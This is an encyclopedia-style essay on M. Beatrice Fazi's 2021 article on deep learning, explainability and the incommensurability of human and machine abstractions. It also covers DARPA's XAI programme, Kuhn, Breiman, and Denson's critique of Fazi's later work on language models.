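# M. Beatrice Fazi's "Beyond Human: Deep Learning, Explainability and Representation" (2021)

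## Deep learning, opacity and the demand for explanation

*Beyond Human*, by M. Beatrice Fazi of the University of Sussex, is an article in the philosophy of technology. It is about deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and the difficulty of explaining what these networks do. *Theory, Culture & Society* published the article online in November 2020 and in print in December 2021, as part of "Algorithmic Thought", a special section that Fazi edited.

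Fazi argues that people and deep networks both form abstractions, or general patterns drawn from particular cases, but that the two kinds share no common measure. She calls this "incommensurability", a term from the philosophy of science. She therefore argues that researchers who want to make AI explainable are wrong to treat explanation as a translation of the machine's abstractions into human ones. She does not say that nobody will ever understand these machines, and she ends with an open question.

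Fazi uses "algorithmic thought" to mean what computing machines do when it is studied as a kind of thinking in its own right, rather than as an imitation of human thinking. In *Introduction*, which opens the special section, Fazi (2021) prefers "thought" to "intelligence" partly because there is no consensus on what thinking is, so it can be conceived differently for living beings and for machines. In the two companion essays, Wolfgang Ernst locates whatever thinking algorithms do in their physical execution, in time, on a material device, while Luciana Parisi treats algorithms as interactive procedures with the potential to overturn racialised and gendered categories of thought. Fazi's case study is deep learning, and her argument depends on some facts about how a network comes to classify things.

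### How a network learns to recognise a zero

Her main example is a handwritten digit. People recognise a zero at a glance, yet programmers had great trouble writing instructions for recognising one. A rule such as "a zero is a closed oval, taller than it is wide" wrongly rejects a zero with a gap at the top and accepts a six with a short tail. Deep learning avoids this problem because nobody has to write the rule.

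Fazi gives no arithmetic, but a small worked case makes the procedure plain. Suppose that the scan measures 28 pixels by 28 and that a number records how dark each pixel is. The scan is then a list of 784 numbers. This list goes to a first "hidden" layer, so called because it lies between the input and the output, and suppose that this layer has 128 units. Each unit multiplies every one of the 784 numbers by a weight of its own, adds up the products, adds one further adjustable number (the bias), and puts the total through a simple function f, which might for instance replace any negative total with zero:

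h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

Without f, or something like it, the extra layers would add nothing, because the whole stack would amount to a single weighted sum. The first layer alone has 784 × 128 weights and 128 biases, or 100,480 adjustable values. It outputs 128 numbers, which computer scientists call the layer's *representation* of the scan. The next layer takes these numbers as input and produces its own representation, and so on up to a last layer with ten outputs, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit with the highest output.

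At first the adjustable values are random and the network's answers are worthless. The programmer then supplies thousands of scans labelled with the correct digit, which makes this *supervised* learning. For each scan, the program measures the error, the distance between the network's output and the right answer. In back-propagation, it works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each value would affect that error, then shifts every value slightly in the direction that lowers it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, whose 1986 paper Fazi quotes, observed that during this process the hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain".

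A feature, in this sense, is a property of the data that the network has learned to pick out and use. One unit might give a high output for a dark stroke down the left side with a pale area beside it. Another might respond to a scatter of light and dark pixels that no language has a word for. Training selects both kinds of pattern only by whether they lower the error. The example interests Fazi because she holds that the network's "concept" of zero is entirely computational, and that a person could not have formed the features that make it up.

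### AlphaGo Zero

In the digit example, people still choose and label the scans. Fazi's other example, which comes from the board game Go, includes a program that learned without this help. In Go, two players place black and white stones to control territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had begun by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules but no human games, and learned by playing against itself.

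Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the method. A neural network takes in the position on the board and gives out two things: a probability for each possible move (p) and a forecast of the winner (v). A search algorithm uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, running 1,600 simulations before each move, and arrives at a better set of move probabilities (π). The program plays out the game on that basis and records who won (z). Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

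l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the forecast approaches the true result, the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the next round of search, which produces stronger games to learn from.

The program began by playing random moves, and over about three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time controls of the original match. Silver and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that did use human data and had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online.

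In *AlphaGo Zero*, announcing the result, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the technique was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In context, this was an engineering point. Records of human play can be expensive or unreliable, for some problems there are none, and a program that learns by copying experts may never surpass them. Fazi saw a philosophical question in this claim. In 2019 she had argued against what she calls the simulative paradigm, the expectation that a thinking machine would replicate human thinking, which she traces to Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, had won by playing differently from humans. Fazi says she does not want to repeat the industry's account of its own products, and she interprets the declared freedom from human knowledge as autonomy from human ways of abstracting.

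That goes further than the phrase itself, and the Go results only partly support it. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted expert moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training, which led them to suggest that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a qualitatively different strategy. But they also report that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what human players know, including standard corner sequences, the life and death of groups, and the value of the initiative. It later came to prefer corner variations that nobody had known, and it was surprisingly late to master "ladders", which human beginners learn almost at once. So a program without human examples arrived at some recognisably human Go, at least as Silver and colleagues describe its play. The games alone cannot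 show whether anything inside the network corresponds to human players' ideas.

### Three kinds of opacity

Engineers call a system a black box when they deal only with its inputs and outputs. Fazi acknowledges in a note that AlphaGo Zero is only partly a black box, since people designed its search algorithm and can follow it. The opaque part is its neural network. If someone asked why the network rated one move above another, a programmer could print out the weights and the numbers each layer passed to the next, but these would tell a Go player very little.

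Fazi characterises the problem using three sources of algorithmic opacity that the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. The first is secrecy, as companies and states hide their algorithms to protect trade secrets or keep an advantage. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people lack the specialised skills of reading and writing code. The third is a mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning.

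Disclosure would cure secrecy and teaching would reduce illiteracy, but neither would resolve the mismatch. A competent programmer given all 100,480 values in the first layer of the digit-reading network would know what each number does in the calculation, but she still could not say why a particular scrawl came out as a zero. With enough patience, she could even redo the calculation by hand, including some hundred thousand multiplications for the first layer, but Fazi writes that this "would hardly count as a meaningful form of understanding". This is why she finds the mismatch the most conceptually challenging of Burrell's three forms of opacity, and why her article is about deep learning rather than corporate secrecy.

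Fazi grants that people open doors without knowing how the handle works, but argues that deep learning differs from such everyday technology because the opaque part is the system's capacity to act on its surroundings. The system selects one outcome among several, such as a person's credit score, with little human engineering of the intermediate steps.

### The case for explainable AI

Advocates of explainable AI (XAI) begin from cases where deep learning informs decisions once made by people, who could be asked for their reasons. These include decisions about loans, insurance, fraud detection and healthcare management. A bank still seems to owe reasons to an applicant it turns down, if only because she cannot contest a mistake she cannot see. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gave this demand some force. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed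 and colleagues (2026) write that the regulation "enshrined" a right to explanation and so made XAI a matter of compliance. Fazi says more cautiously that it "sketches the contours" of such a right.

A different argument starts with the people who have to work with these systems. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha imagine an intelligence analyst whose software recommends certain activity for further investigation. Such software raises many false alarms, and the analyst must decide which recommendations to pass on. Trusting them all would be as bad as suspecting them all, so she needs *appropriate* trust, which requires knowing when the system tends to succeed and when it tends to fail. Gunning and Aha's list of users' questions includes "Why not something else?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

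DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced its four-year XAI programme in 2016 and began it in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The programme aimed to make models more explainable without much loss of accuracy, and to enable users to understand, appropriately trust and manage them. Its organisers assumed some tension between accuracy and explainability, and regarded deep learning as the most accurate of the available techniques and the hardest to explain. Afroogh and colleagues credit the programme with turning a scattered interest into a formal field of research.

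Each team was to pair an explainable model with an explanation interface. Gunning and Aha give the example of a picture of a cat. An ordinary classifier outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The system they wanted would also list the animal's fur, whiskers and claws, and show the user which part of the image mattered. They describe three ways to get such a model. Teams could modify a deep network so that it learned more explainable features. They could use another kind of model with a more legible structure, such as one built from causal relations. Or they could treat a model as a black box, experiment with its inputs, and fit a simpler model to its behaviour.

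A team led by the company Charles River Analytics used software to search the inside of a trained network for concepts that users had defined beforehand. The software systematically included or removed each concept to see how it affected the output, then composed the results into a narrative for the user. The approach assumes that human concepts have some counterpart in the network. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the public page for the programme, makes a similar assumption when it promises interfaces capable of "translating models into understandable and useful explanation dialogues", and Fazi aims her criticism at the word "translating".

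The programme tested its systems on people because the value of an explanation depends on what someone can do with it. Participants received full, partial or no explanations, and the teams measured their satisfaction, task performance, trust, and ability to predict the system's behaviour. By July 2021, according to Turek in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA slide presentation, the studies had involved some 12,700 participants. They preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that did not. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for help to matter. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case unusual, and the effort of interpreting them could hinder performance. Letting users advise the system raised trust much more than explanations alone did. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), reviewing their own part in the programme, concluded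 that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation of use.

In one of Turek's examples, radiologists received explanations from a program that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images. The explanations were other images, chosen to teach the user why the program had decided as it did. The radiologists were then better at predicting the program's verdict than at predicting the condition itself. This is a success for DARPA's purposes, because someone who can predict what a system will do can judge when to rely on it. But a person can learn to predict a verdict without learning which features produced it.

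The field has grown a great deal since then, but Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) judge in *Position* that explanations still rarely influence real work. They used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from the leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in only 11 per cent. Afroogh and colleagues would stop using after-the-fact explanations to win users' trust and would have experts verify the systems' outputs. They would keep the study of models' inner workings, including mechanistic interpretability, as a technical discipline.

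## Fazi's argument that human and machine abstractions share no common measure

Fazi's objection to explainable AI would stand even if its explanations worked better than they do, because she doubts that an explanation can translate a network's abstractions into human terms at all. Her article never lists its premises in order, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody should judge computing machines by how well they imitate people. Fazi brings this premise from her earlier work on the "simulative paradigm".
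2. A model that aims only at accurate prediction does not have to be simpler than the thing it models, so abstraction no longer has to mean simplification. She draws this from the statistician Leo Breiman.
3. A deep network recognises a handwritten zero by features that people did not form and could not have formed.
4. Two parties can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common, and people and machines have none.
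5. Explainability is therefore a problem of representation and communication, and translation is the wrong model for it.

### Abstraction without imitation or simplification

In *Can a machine think (anything new)?* (2018, in print 2019), Fazi argues that AI's critics can also fall within the simulative paradigm, since anyone who dismisses machine thought as a poor copy of lived thought is still measuring it against human thought. She accepts that human thinking grows out of lived experience and computation does not, but she refuses to rank one below the other.

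Most of her examples in that paper are conventional programs, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions a second, and trading software that buys and sells on a strategy people programmed in advance. Near the end, Fazi turns to machine learning and argues that nobody can judge a network's learning by the standard of simulated behaviour, because nobody can tell what is going on inside it. This inference is weak, because Turing's imitation game tested only a machine's answers and didn't require anyone to see inside it.

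Fazi takes a different way of thinking about what models are for from Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs x into outputs y, and described two cultures of statistics. Data modellers, 98 per cent of statisticians by his estimate, assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear equation, estimate its coefficients, and take the result as a picture of how nature works. Algorithmic modellers leave the inside unknown and look for any function f(x) that predicts y well on new cases. The function might be a neural network, or a "forest" of decision trees that vote on the answer.

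Fazi concludes that the function of abstraction has changed. A statistician abstracts by drawing a simple picture from messy data, whereas a neural network builds a second black box alongside nature's. That task doesn't require people to be able to understand the result.

She goes further and writes that such models "do not aim to represent and thus do not wish to explain". Breiman's work gives this claim little support. She quotes his slogan "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", but by information he meant information about nature's mechanism. One of his examples uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables each. Logistic regression, a standard data model, wrongly predicted who would survive in 17.4 per cent of cases, not much better than the 20.6 per cent error from assuming that everyone survives. A random forest reduced the error to 12.3 per cent.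 To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the error rose. Two variables stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error of only 14.3 per cent. The regression had identified two others, but when he ran it on those two alone, the error was 22.9 per cent.

He advised seeking accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. So he supports the claim that a good model need not be simple, but not the claim that its makers have given up on explanation. His remark that the machine-learning community judged every model by its predictive accuracy better supports Fazi's contrast.

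### Features and common ground

Fazi uses the example of the zero to argue that the network not only takes in data differently from a person, as a camera differs from an eye, but also generalises differently. She does not equate learning features with forming concepts, and treats them together only because generalisation is central to both. But she then claims without qualification that a person could not have abstracted the network's representations, and her evidence is thin. She cites a textbook in which Ethem Alpaydin writes that designers usually do not know the input's structure, so the corresponding concepts become "hidden". She also quotes Silvie Spreeuwenberg's remark that people may lack words for some of the concepts in a model. Neither source shows that people could not come to form these concepts, and Fazi does not examine the features of any network.

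Fazi's premise about common experience is that people can express and share an abstraction only if the communicator and the receiver have an experience in common. She argues that people and machines have no common "phenomenological or existential ground", meaning that a machine has no conscious point of view from which things appear to it and no life to lead. A child encounters round shapes in plates and wheels and when trying to draw them, whereas the network only processes matrices of numbers.

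Fazi adds that this is not strictly a claim in cognitive science, because she is not stressing how similar or different human and machine processing are. But her argument seems to need such a claim, since saying that nobody could have formed the network's features implies a limit on human cognition.

### The side and the diagonal

The idea of incommensurability comes from Greek geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. To prove this, suppose that such a unit exists, and let the largest one fit q times into the side and p times into the diagonal, so that p and q have no common factor. By Pythagoras's theorem, p² = 2q², so p² is even. Then p is even too and equals 2r for some whole number r. Substituting gives 4r² = 2q², or q² = 2r², so q is also even. But then p and q have the common factor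 2, which contradicts the assumption that they have none.

The two lengths are still easy to compare. Cut the side into equal parts and count how many of those parts come closest to the length of the diagonal:

| Parts in the side | Closest number in the diagonal | Ratio | Distance from the true ratio, √2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.4000 | 0.0142 |
| 12 | 17 | 1.4167 | 0.0025 |
| 29 | 41 | 1.4138 | 0.0004 |

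Each row gives the next. From a side of 5 and a diagonal of 7, adding the two gives the new side, 12, and adding twice the side to the diagonal gives the new diagonal, 17. The ratio of diagonal to side never equals √2, but later rows bring it as close as anyone could want. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used the same geometry to answer critics who thought that "incommensurable" meant "incomparable". Marletta (2013), in *Truth and Historicism in Kuhn's Thesis of Methodological Incommensurability*, quotes his reply that incommensurable magnitudes "can be compared to any required degree of approximation".

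Fazi also holds that incommensurable things can still be compared, but the geometric analogy supports this claim less well for her than for Kuhn. A side and a diagonal are both lengths, and two scientific theories are both the work of people. Fazi, however, says that her long-term aim is a "radical version" of the concept for beings of different kinds. Things of different kinds, such as a length and a weight, also have no common unit, but fractions cannot approximate the ratio of one to the other.

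### Kuhn, Feyerabend and the limits of translation

Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both applied the term to scientific theories in 1962. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled that he had used it more broadly and that Feyerabend had made more sweeping claims. They agreed that words such as "force" and "element" often change meaning when the theory changes, and that nobody can then define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

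The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of the word "planet". Ptolemy's astronomy counts the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus's does the reverse. The claim that planets orbit the sun makes no sense to a Ptolemaic astronomer. Kuhn's version of incommensurability also covered scientists' methods and standards, and even what they perceive.

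Feyerabend meant something narrower, that neither theory follows logically from the other. "Mass" does not mean the same in Newton's physics as in Einstein's, so he thought nobody could strictly deduce Newton's results from relativity. He was attacking a then-dominant account of explanation, that to explain a statement is to deduce it from a theory. Fazi values the concept partly because both philosophers developed it while asking what a scientific explanation can achieve.

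Kuhn's later work matters more to her argument. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, describes how he changed his mind. He first told his critics that scientists who talk past each other could become translators. He later decided that he had been describing language learning, which makes a person bilingual but does not guarantee that a translation exists. One of his examples was phlogiston theory, an early account of combustion. A historian can learn what the old chemists meant, but a modern chemist can restate only some of the theory's sentences, because "principle" has lost its chemical meaning and "element" has acquired new uses.

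Kuhn had done this himself as a student. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle's remarks on motion seemed absurd to him until he saw that the Greek word also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. In the abstract of *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, he calls it "both possible and essential" to interpret an older theory in a later language, but neither possible nor essential to translate it.

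Fazi adopts this distinction between translation and interpretation. An incommensurable term has no equivalent in the other language, but people can still make it intelligible. She says that the abstractions a deep network forms now "require interpretation" if they are to mean anything to people. She objects that explainable AI confuses interpretation with translation.

### DARPA and the black box

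Fazi directs this complaint at DARPA's explainable AI programme, which she says tries to bring what lies beyond human knowledge back within the range of human representation. In her view, the programme looks for meaningful representations of the machine's abstractions that only people need, since the machine may run just as well without them. She adds that there is no obvious way to design a system that explains itself, and no agreement on what its explanation should represent. She asks whether researchers would arrive at a shared account of what a successful explanation is if they gave enough "speculative credit and attention" to the machine's incommensurable operations, but leaves this question to future research.

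DARPA's organisers could have accepted much of this, because they wanted explanations for the sake of the people using the systems. The charge of confusing interpretation with translation is more serious. It applies to the team that searched a network for concepts its users had defined beforehand, but hardly to the system that showed radiologists example images until they could predict its outputs, because that system did not put any of its features into human terms. Fazi's alternative is also sketchy, since she calls for a theory of knowledge specific to computational agents but gives no example of an explanation it would supply.

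The article closes by alluding to Langdon Winner, who in 1993 accused sociologists of technology of opening the black box and finding it empty. Fazi suggests that explainable AI may run a similar risk. In her version, the box is full of abstractions, but researchers may discover that there is "nothing to translate or to render", because a human representation of them was never possible.

That ending is less final than it sounds, since the sentence about Winner is conditional ("if there is indeed such a risk"). Elsewhere Fazi writes that no adequate human representations of these procedures exist "at present", and calls a satisfactory translation "difficult or even impossible". She is even more cautious in her introduction to the special section, where she describes deep-learning systems as inexpressible only "in part" and "currently".

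Fazi also denies that her view is relativist. She wants comparisons between people and machines to be faithful to what is specific to each, so she objects to calling AlphaGo Zero "superhuman", which places the program higher on a human scale. She prefers "non-human" or "inhuman". Comparison is "to an extent, necessary", she writes, but it will always be partial because people can only represent machines in human terms. She also writes that human and machine abstractions "cannot be measured against each other". Both statements might be true, just as people can compare the side and diagonal of a square even though the two have no common unit.

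### Testing the steps

Networks and people share at least a common measure of results, even though they reach "zero" by different routes. People supplied the labels that the network learned to match, and Fazi acknowledges in a note that the needed output is known in advance. People and programs can also take the same test. Breiman describes a program, built from decision trees, that misread 0.7 per cent of a test set of 50,000 handwritten numerals, a rate he calls close to the limits of human error.

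Machines also differ from one another in how they reach their results. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions, each with a different picture of the data and all about equally accurate. Those networks shared everything Fazi could mean by a machine's ground. If different features were enough for incommensurability, two copies of the same program would be incommensurable, and the gap between machines and people would not be special.

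Fazi could answer that two parties can agree on results without sharing a concept. Two dealers may reject the same forged coins, one because of their weight and the other because of their engraving. Her claim is about "abstractive choices", or what the network generalises from, and its labels do not settle what those are. She could also point to AlphaGo Zero, whose autonomy she calls "doubled" because the program generated its own training games as well as its own moves. This answer is fair, but it depends entirely on the claim that people could not have formed the network's features, and only a study of actual features could support that claim.

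The premise about common experience has a different problem. Two people may need some shared experience to converse, but an engineer can explain why a bridge fell without having anything in common with the bridge. Breiman's scrambling test likewise showed which facts about a patient the forest relied on, without anyone needing to have anything in common with the forest.

Fazi's text allows two replies. First, an account of the mechanism may leave out what people wanted to know, as when a programmer prints out all the weights and understands no more than before. Second, people affected by a decision reasonably want to know why a pattern counted as grounds for it, as well as what caused the output. She could add that Breiman's test began with 19 variables that people had already chosen and named, whereas a single pixel means nothing to people. These replies show that some explanations of a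 mechanism are useless, but they don't show that a useful explanation requires shared experience.

The trading program, one of Fazi's earlier examples, has no more lived experience than a neural network, yet whoever wrote its strategy can say why it bought a stock. Fazi can reply that the abstractions in that program were human from the start. She says that programming used to consist largely in making human abstractions work inside machines, and that deep learning reverses this. But then the opacity comes from how the network acquired its features, not from its lack of lived experience.

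Finally, "at present" is an odd qualification for a limit that follows from what people and machines are, since no discovery will give a network human experience. On the most charitable reading, Fazi thinks that this difference in experience is permanent, so the network's abstractions never had a human equivalent to find, but that what people can represent may change. She says that programmers do "not yet" fully understand what these networks learn. They might acquire new concepts for it, as Kuhn did for Aristotle's "motion".

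This reading makes the article consistent, although Fazi's closing remark that the possibility of human representation "never existed" goes further than this reading allows. It also raises a problem for the premise about experience. Kuhn learned from another human, who wrote about things Kuhn also knew, such as falling stones and growing plants. Someone trying to learn a network's concept of zero has only the scans, the network's responses to them and the numbers inside the network. If that is enough, people can acquire a machine's abstraction without sharing its experience, and the premise is too strong. If it is not, Fazi should have written "ever" instead of "at present".

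## Objections and uses among philosophers and critical AI scholars

The fullest published exchange about Fazi's idea of incommensurability began with her later article on large language models, *The Computational Search for Unity* (Fazi, 2024). Models such as ChatGPT are an awkward case for the 2021 argument because their outputs are sentences that anyone can read. The later article therefore focuses on the process inside the model that produces these sentences, rather than on the sentences themselves.

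### A world inside the model

People often call AI-generated text "synthetic" to mean artificial, but Fazi uses an older sense of the word, in which synthesis is combining many things into one. She starts from Immanuel Kant's view that a mind must connect its separate perceptions and ideas before it can know anything. She argues that a language model also has to connect things. It represents words as vectors, or lists of numbers, and its layers compute these vectors in relation to one another. She calls this "synoptic computing", from the Greek for seeing all together.

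She accepts the usual objection that the model has no contact with the things its words refer to. A model can link the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", she writes, but not with anyone's childhood summers by the Mediterranean. Still, she holds that the vectors and their relations form a stable, if imperfect, whole, which is "not the world as such but a world". On this account, the model has its own representational reality rather than a poor picture of ours.

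### Denson's objection

Shane Denson, a media theorist at Stanford University, agrees with much of this. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson (2025) accepts that language models produce real language and do so by synthesis. He mainly objects to the step from "the world" to "a world".

His title adapts that of a 1974 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who attacked the idea of a conceptual scheme, a system of concepts through which a thinker or a language is said to organise the world. Believers in such schemes say that speakers of very different languages, or researchers before and after a scientific revolution, live in different worlds. Davidson asked how anyone could know this. He proposed identifying schemes with languages, so that two schemes would differ completely only if nobody could translate between them. But we recognise a language by making sense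 of a good part of it, so an observer who heard wholly untranslatable sounds would have no reason to think they were a language. The observer also could not step outside both schemes to compare each with a reality that no scheme had organised.

Davidson allowed for partial failures of translation, but only against a background of agreement. Denson gives the example of a philosopher friend who says that the cat is on the mat. He takes this for a stock example about language until she points to a cat at the door. He can correct his mistake because the two of them already agree about cats, mats, doors and most other things.

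Denson applies the same reasoning to "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. If a model cites a journal article that does not exist, a reader can call this a mistake only by assuming that the model's other sentences are about the journals and authors the reader knows. If the model's words described a separate world, there would be no mistake. Denson concludes that these models mostly refer, though fallibly, to the world that everyone shares. They can do this without senses or beliefs of their own because the people who wrote their training text had both.

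Someone might answer that the separate world lies in the vectors, not in the text. Denson replies that the machine's conversion of words into vectors and back is not translation, because translation holds between languages and he sees no reason to think that the machine uses its vectors as a language. Since there is nothing to translate, there is no failure of translation either. He compares the machine with a brain, whose electrical and chemical activity makes speech possible without being speech, and nobody considers it a problem that this activity can't be translated.

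Denson does not cite the 2021 article, but this argument is a more serious challenge to it than anything he takes from Davidson. The network that reads handwritten digits produces no sentences, so Davidson's test for recognising a language hardly applies to it, but Fazi described its incommensurability with human thought as a "translation failure". If Denson is right, that description is wrong, and explaining the network would be more like explaining what a patch of the brain does, which may be very hard but not in the way that translating a poem is. Fazi could welcome half of this conclusion, since she too says that explanation is not translation. But she took the concept of incommensurability from Kuhn and Feyerabend, who applied it to theories stated in language, and Denson's argument makes it doubtful that the concept applies to vectors.

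### Fazi's reply

In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi (2025) herself makes the connection to her 2021 article. She argues that Davidson misdescribed his opponents when he took them to mean that what is real in one scheme may be unreal in another. Kuhn had rejected the relativist label by 1970, and later confined incommensurability to particular groups of related terms. She concedes that Feyerabend came closer to relativism, but he thought that people could overcome translation difficulties through practice and immersion. She also argues that Davidson wrongly equated interpretation with translation.

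The last point is her best answer to Davidson. Kuhn's historian learns the old chemists' vocabulary without being able to translate all of it, yet never doubts that it is language. Davidson might reply that his argument requires only that the historian can explain the untranslatable words at length in modern English. If so, he and Kuhn disagree less than either supposed, and Davidson has no objection to incommensurability in Kuhn's modest sense.

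Fazi's version is less modest, however. Kuhn's local failures make sense because the two sides share so much else. Two chemists may disagree about what an "element" is while agreeing about the flask, the flame and the reading on the scales. In 2021 Fazi wanted a "radical version" of the concept, and in her reply she repeats that machines and humans "share no common experiential ground". If the incommensurability between people and machines is local, she needs to say what they have in common, and if it is total, she still faces Davidson's question of how anyone would know that.

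She answers that hallucinations are errors only for the people who read the output. She compares them with glitches, which disturb users far more than they disturb the machine. The model continues a text with probable words. It exchanges tokens, or units of text, with its users, but not necessarily meanings. This weakens Denson's argument, because a reader's ability to spot an error doesn't prove that the machine was describing the reader's world. A stopped clock, for example, shows the wrong time without referring to anything.

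But Fazi also says that, from the model's perspective, its outputs are true to the extent that they cohere with its encodings. An invented citation would then be as true as a genuine one, because the model produced both from the same encodings. It is hard to see what output could count as false by this standard, and if none could, calling the outputs true gives little support to the idea that the model has a world. She would do better to say that the model's outputs are neither true nor false for the model.

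She proposes that there are three worlds: the machines', the humans' and a shared one that people have yet to work out. She compares the machines to visitors from another planet, who would still come from their own world even if we built a common space with them. This comparison supports Denson's view more than hers. Aliens would have bodies and a home planet, and people would presumably start to learn their language by pointing at things both sides could perceive, which is roughly how Davidson thought interpretation begins. A language model's "world" is a set of relations derived from human writing. Those relations may well have a structure of their own that deserves study, but Denson can agree to that without accepting that there is more than one world.

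Fazi does not directly answer his argument that vectors and words stand in no relation of translation at all, successful or failed. Instead she writes that the crux "is not per se untranslatability", which is a change from 2021. Her case now depends mainly on the lack of common experience, which she traces to a difference between life and mechanism. Davidson's argument has less force against this claim, but the claim was already the weakest premise of the 2021 article, since people explain many things with which they share no experience.

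Denson and Fazi also disagree about whether a language model needs any inner unity. Denson thinks that Fazi follows Kant too closely here, since Kant's synthesis depends on a unified "I think". He prefers an idea from Edmund Husserl and the early Jean-Paul Sartre, in which experience comes together before anyone reflects on it, as the sides of a tree do for someone walking around it. Fazi answers that Kant's subject is a logical condition of knowledge and doesn't have to be a person, and that the unity she means belongs to "a structure, not a self". She also rejects Denson's suggestion to set representation aside, because computers work by representing things. Denson's alternative seems an odd way to escape a human-centred model of the machine, since it also draws on human experience.

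Work on image generators suggests that the unity may be looser than the phrase "a world" implies. In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) starts from Fazi's account of synthesis. Many older image generators pass everything through one narrow layer, whose values determine almost the whole picture. Schaerf calls this synthesis in the strict sense. Diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step, have no such layer. She generated two images in parallel and, one layer at a time, inserted the representation from the second into the process generating the first. Some layers mostly controlled the composition, others the content, and others the colours and surface detail. She concludes that diffusion models achieve synthesis only in a broad sense, through the combined work of specialised parts.

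Fazi's phrase "a togetherness of distributed representations" is compatible with this result. But Schaerf could use ordinary words such as "structure" and "content" to describe what the layers did, so at least at that coarse level, people did not need a new vocabulary to say what part of a network was for.

### Mystery and responsibility

Some critical scholars of AI have a more political worry about talk of alien or superhuman machines. In *Enchanted Determinism: Power without Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) use the first part of their title for talk of deep learning that combines claims of superhuman accuracy with an admission that nobody can fully explain it. They warn that when a system's output seems to come from a process beyond human understanding, its builders and users can both appear to have had no part in it. Such talk also hides the labour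 of collecting and labelling the data.

One way to resist the mystique of machine learning is to treat it as an instrument, like a telescope with imperfect lenses, and ask who made it and what it distorts. Somebody chose which records to collect and what to predict from them, and any prejudices in those records will affect the result.

Some of Fazi's language is open to Campolo and Crawford's criticism, though they were not replying to her. In the 2021 article, she writes of the "instructions the machine gives itself". Yet in her digit example, those instructions followed a long series of human ones, from the choice of scans to the definition of an error. But she also rejects the word "superhuman", and in her reply to Denson she recommends scepticism about what AI businesses say.

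Fazi also explains why scholars should study the technology itself. Sociologists of technology had long urged scholars to open the black box, meaning to show how the interests of different social groups shaped a design that might have turned out otherwise. Fazi finds this approach useful for studying who is involved in deep learning and what they want from it. But she disagrees with the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's claim that scholars could ask how people make technology without asking what technology is. She writes that the opacity of a deep network is "first of all, a technical condition". Someone who knew the complete history of the laboratory, its funders and its data workers would still not know what a given hidden unit responds to.

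Fazi and her potential critics can both be right about this. When a bank refuses a loan because of a neural network's score, the bank has chosen the records, chosen the outcome to predict and decided to act on the score. It owes the applicant an account of those choices even if no one can interpret the network's hidden layers, and it evades that duty if it offers the network's opacity as its answer. Fazi's article doesn't recommend this, but a bank could defend itself with her closing suggestion that there may be nothing in the black box for people to represent.

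### Uses of the argument

The 2021 article has attracted scattered interest in several fields but no sustained debate about its premises. CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science, technology and medicine, has listed it for an event alongside a paper by the sociologist David Beer. Two computing papers use its thesis directly.

*Arity and Abstraction*, an essay in Glass Bead (2017), applied incommensurability to neural networks before Fazi did, and the book it comes from also predates her article. It takes the concept from Feyerabend and from a criticism of him by Hilary Putnam. The essay represents reason as all the meaningful statements that a grammar can generate, then appeals to Cantor's theorem, by which a set always has more subsets than members. Three statements, for instance, have eight subsets, counting the empty one and the full one. Since no list of statements can contain every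 set of statements, the essay concludes that no list exhausts reason, and that human reason cannot presume to mark the limits of what AI might do. But the theorem applies to any reasoner, human or mechanical, so it gives no reason to think that the two have different concepts.

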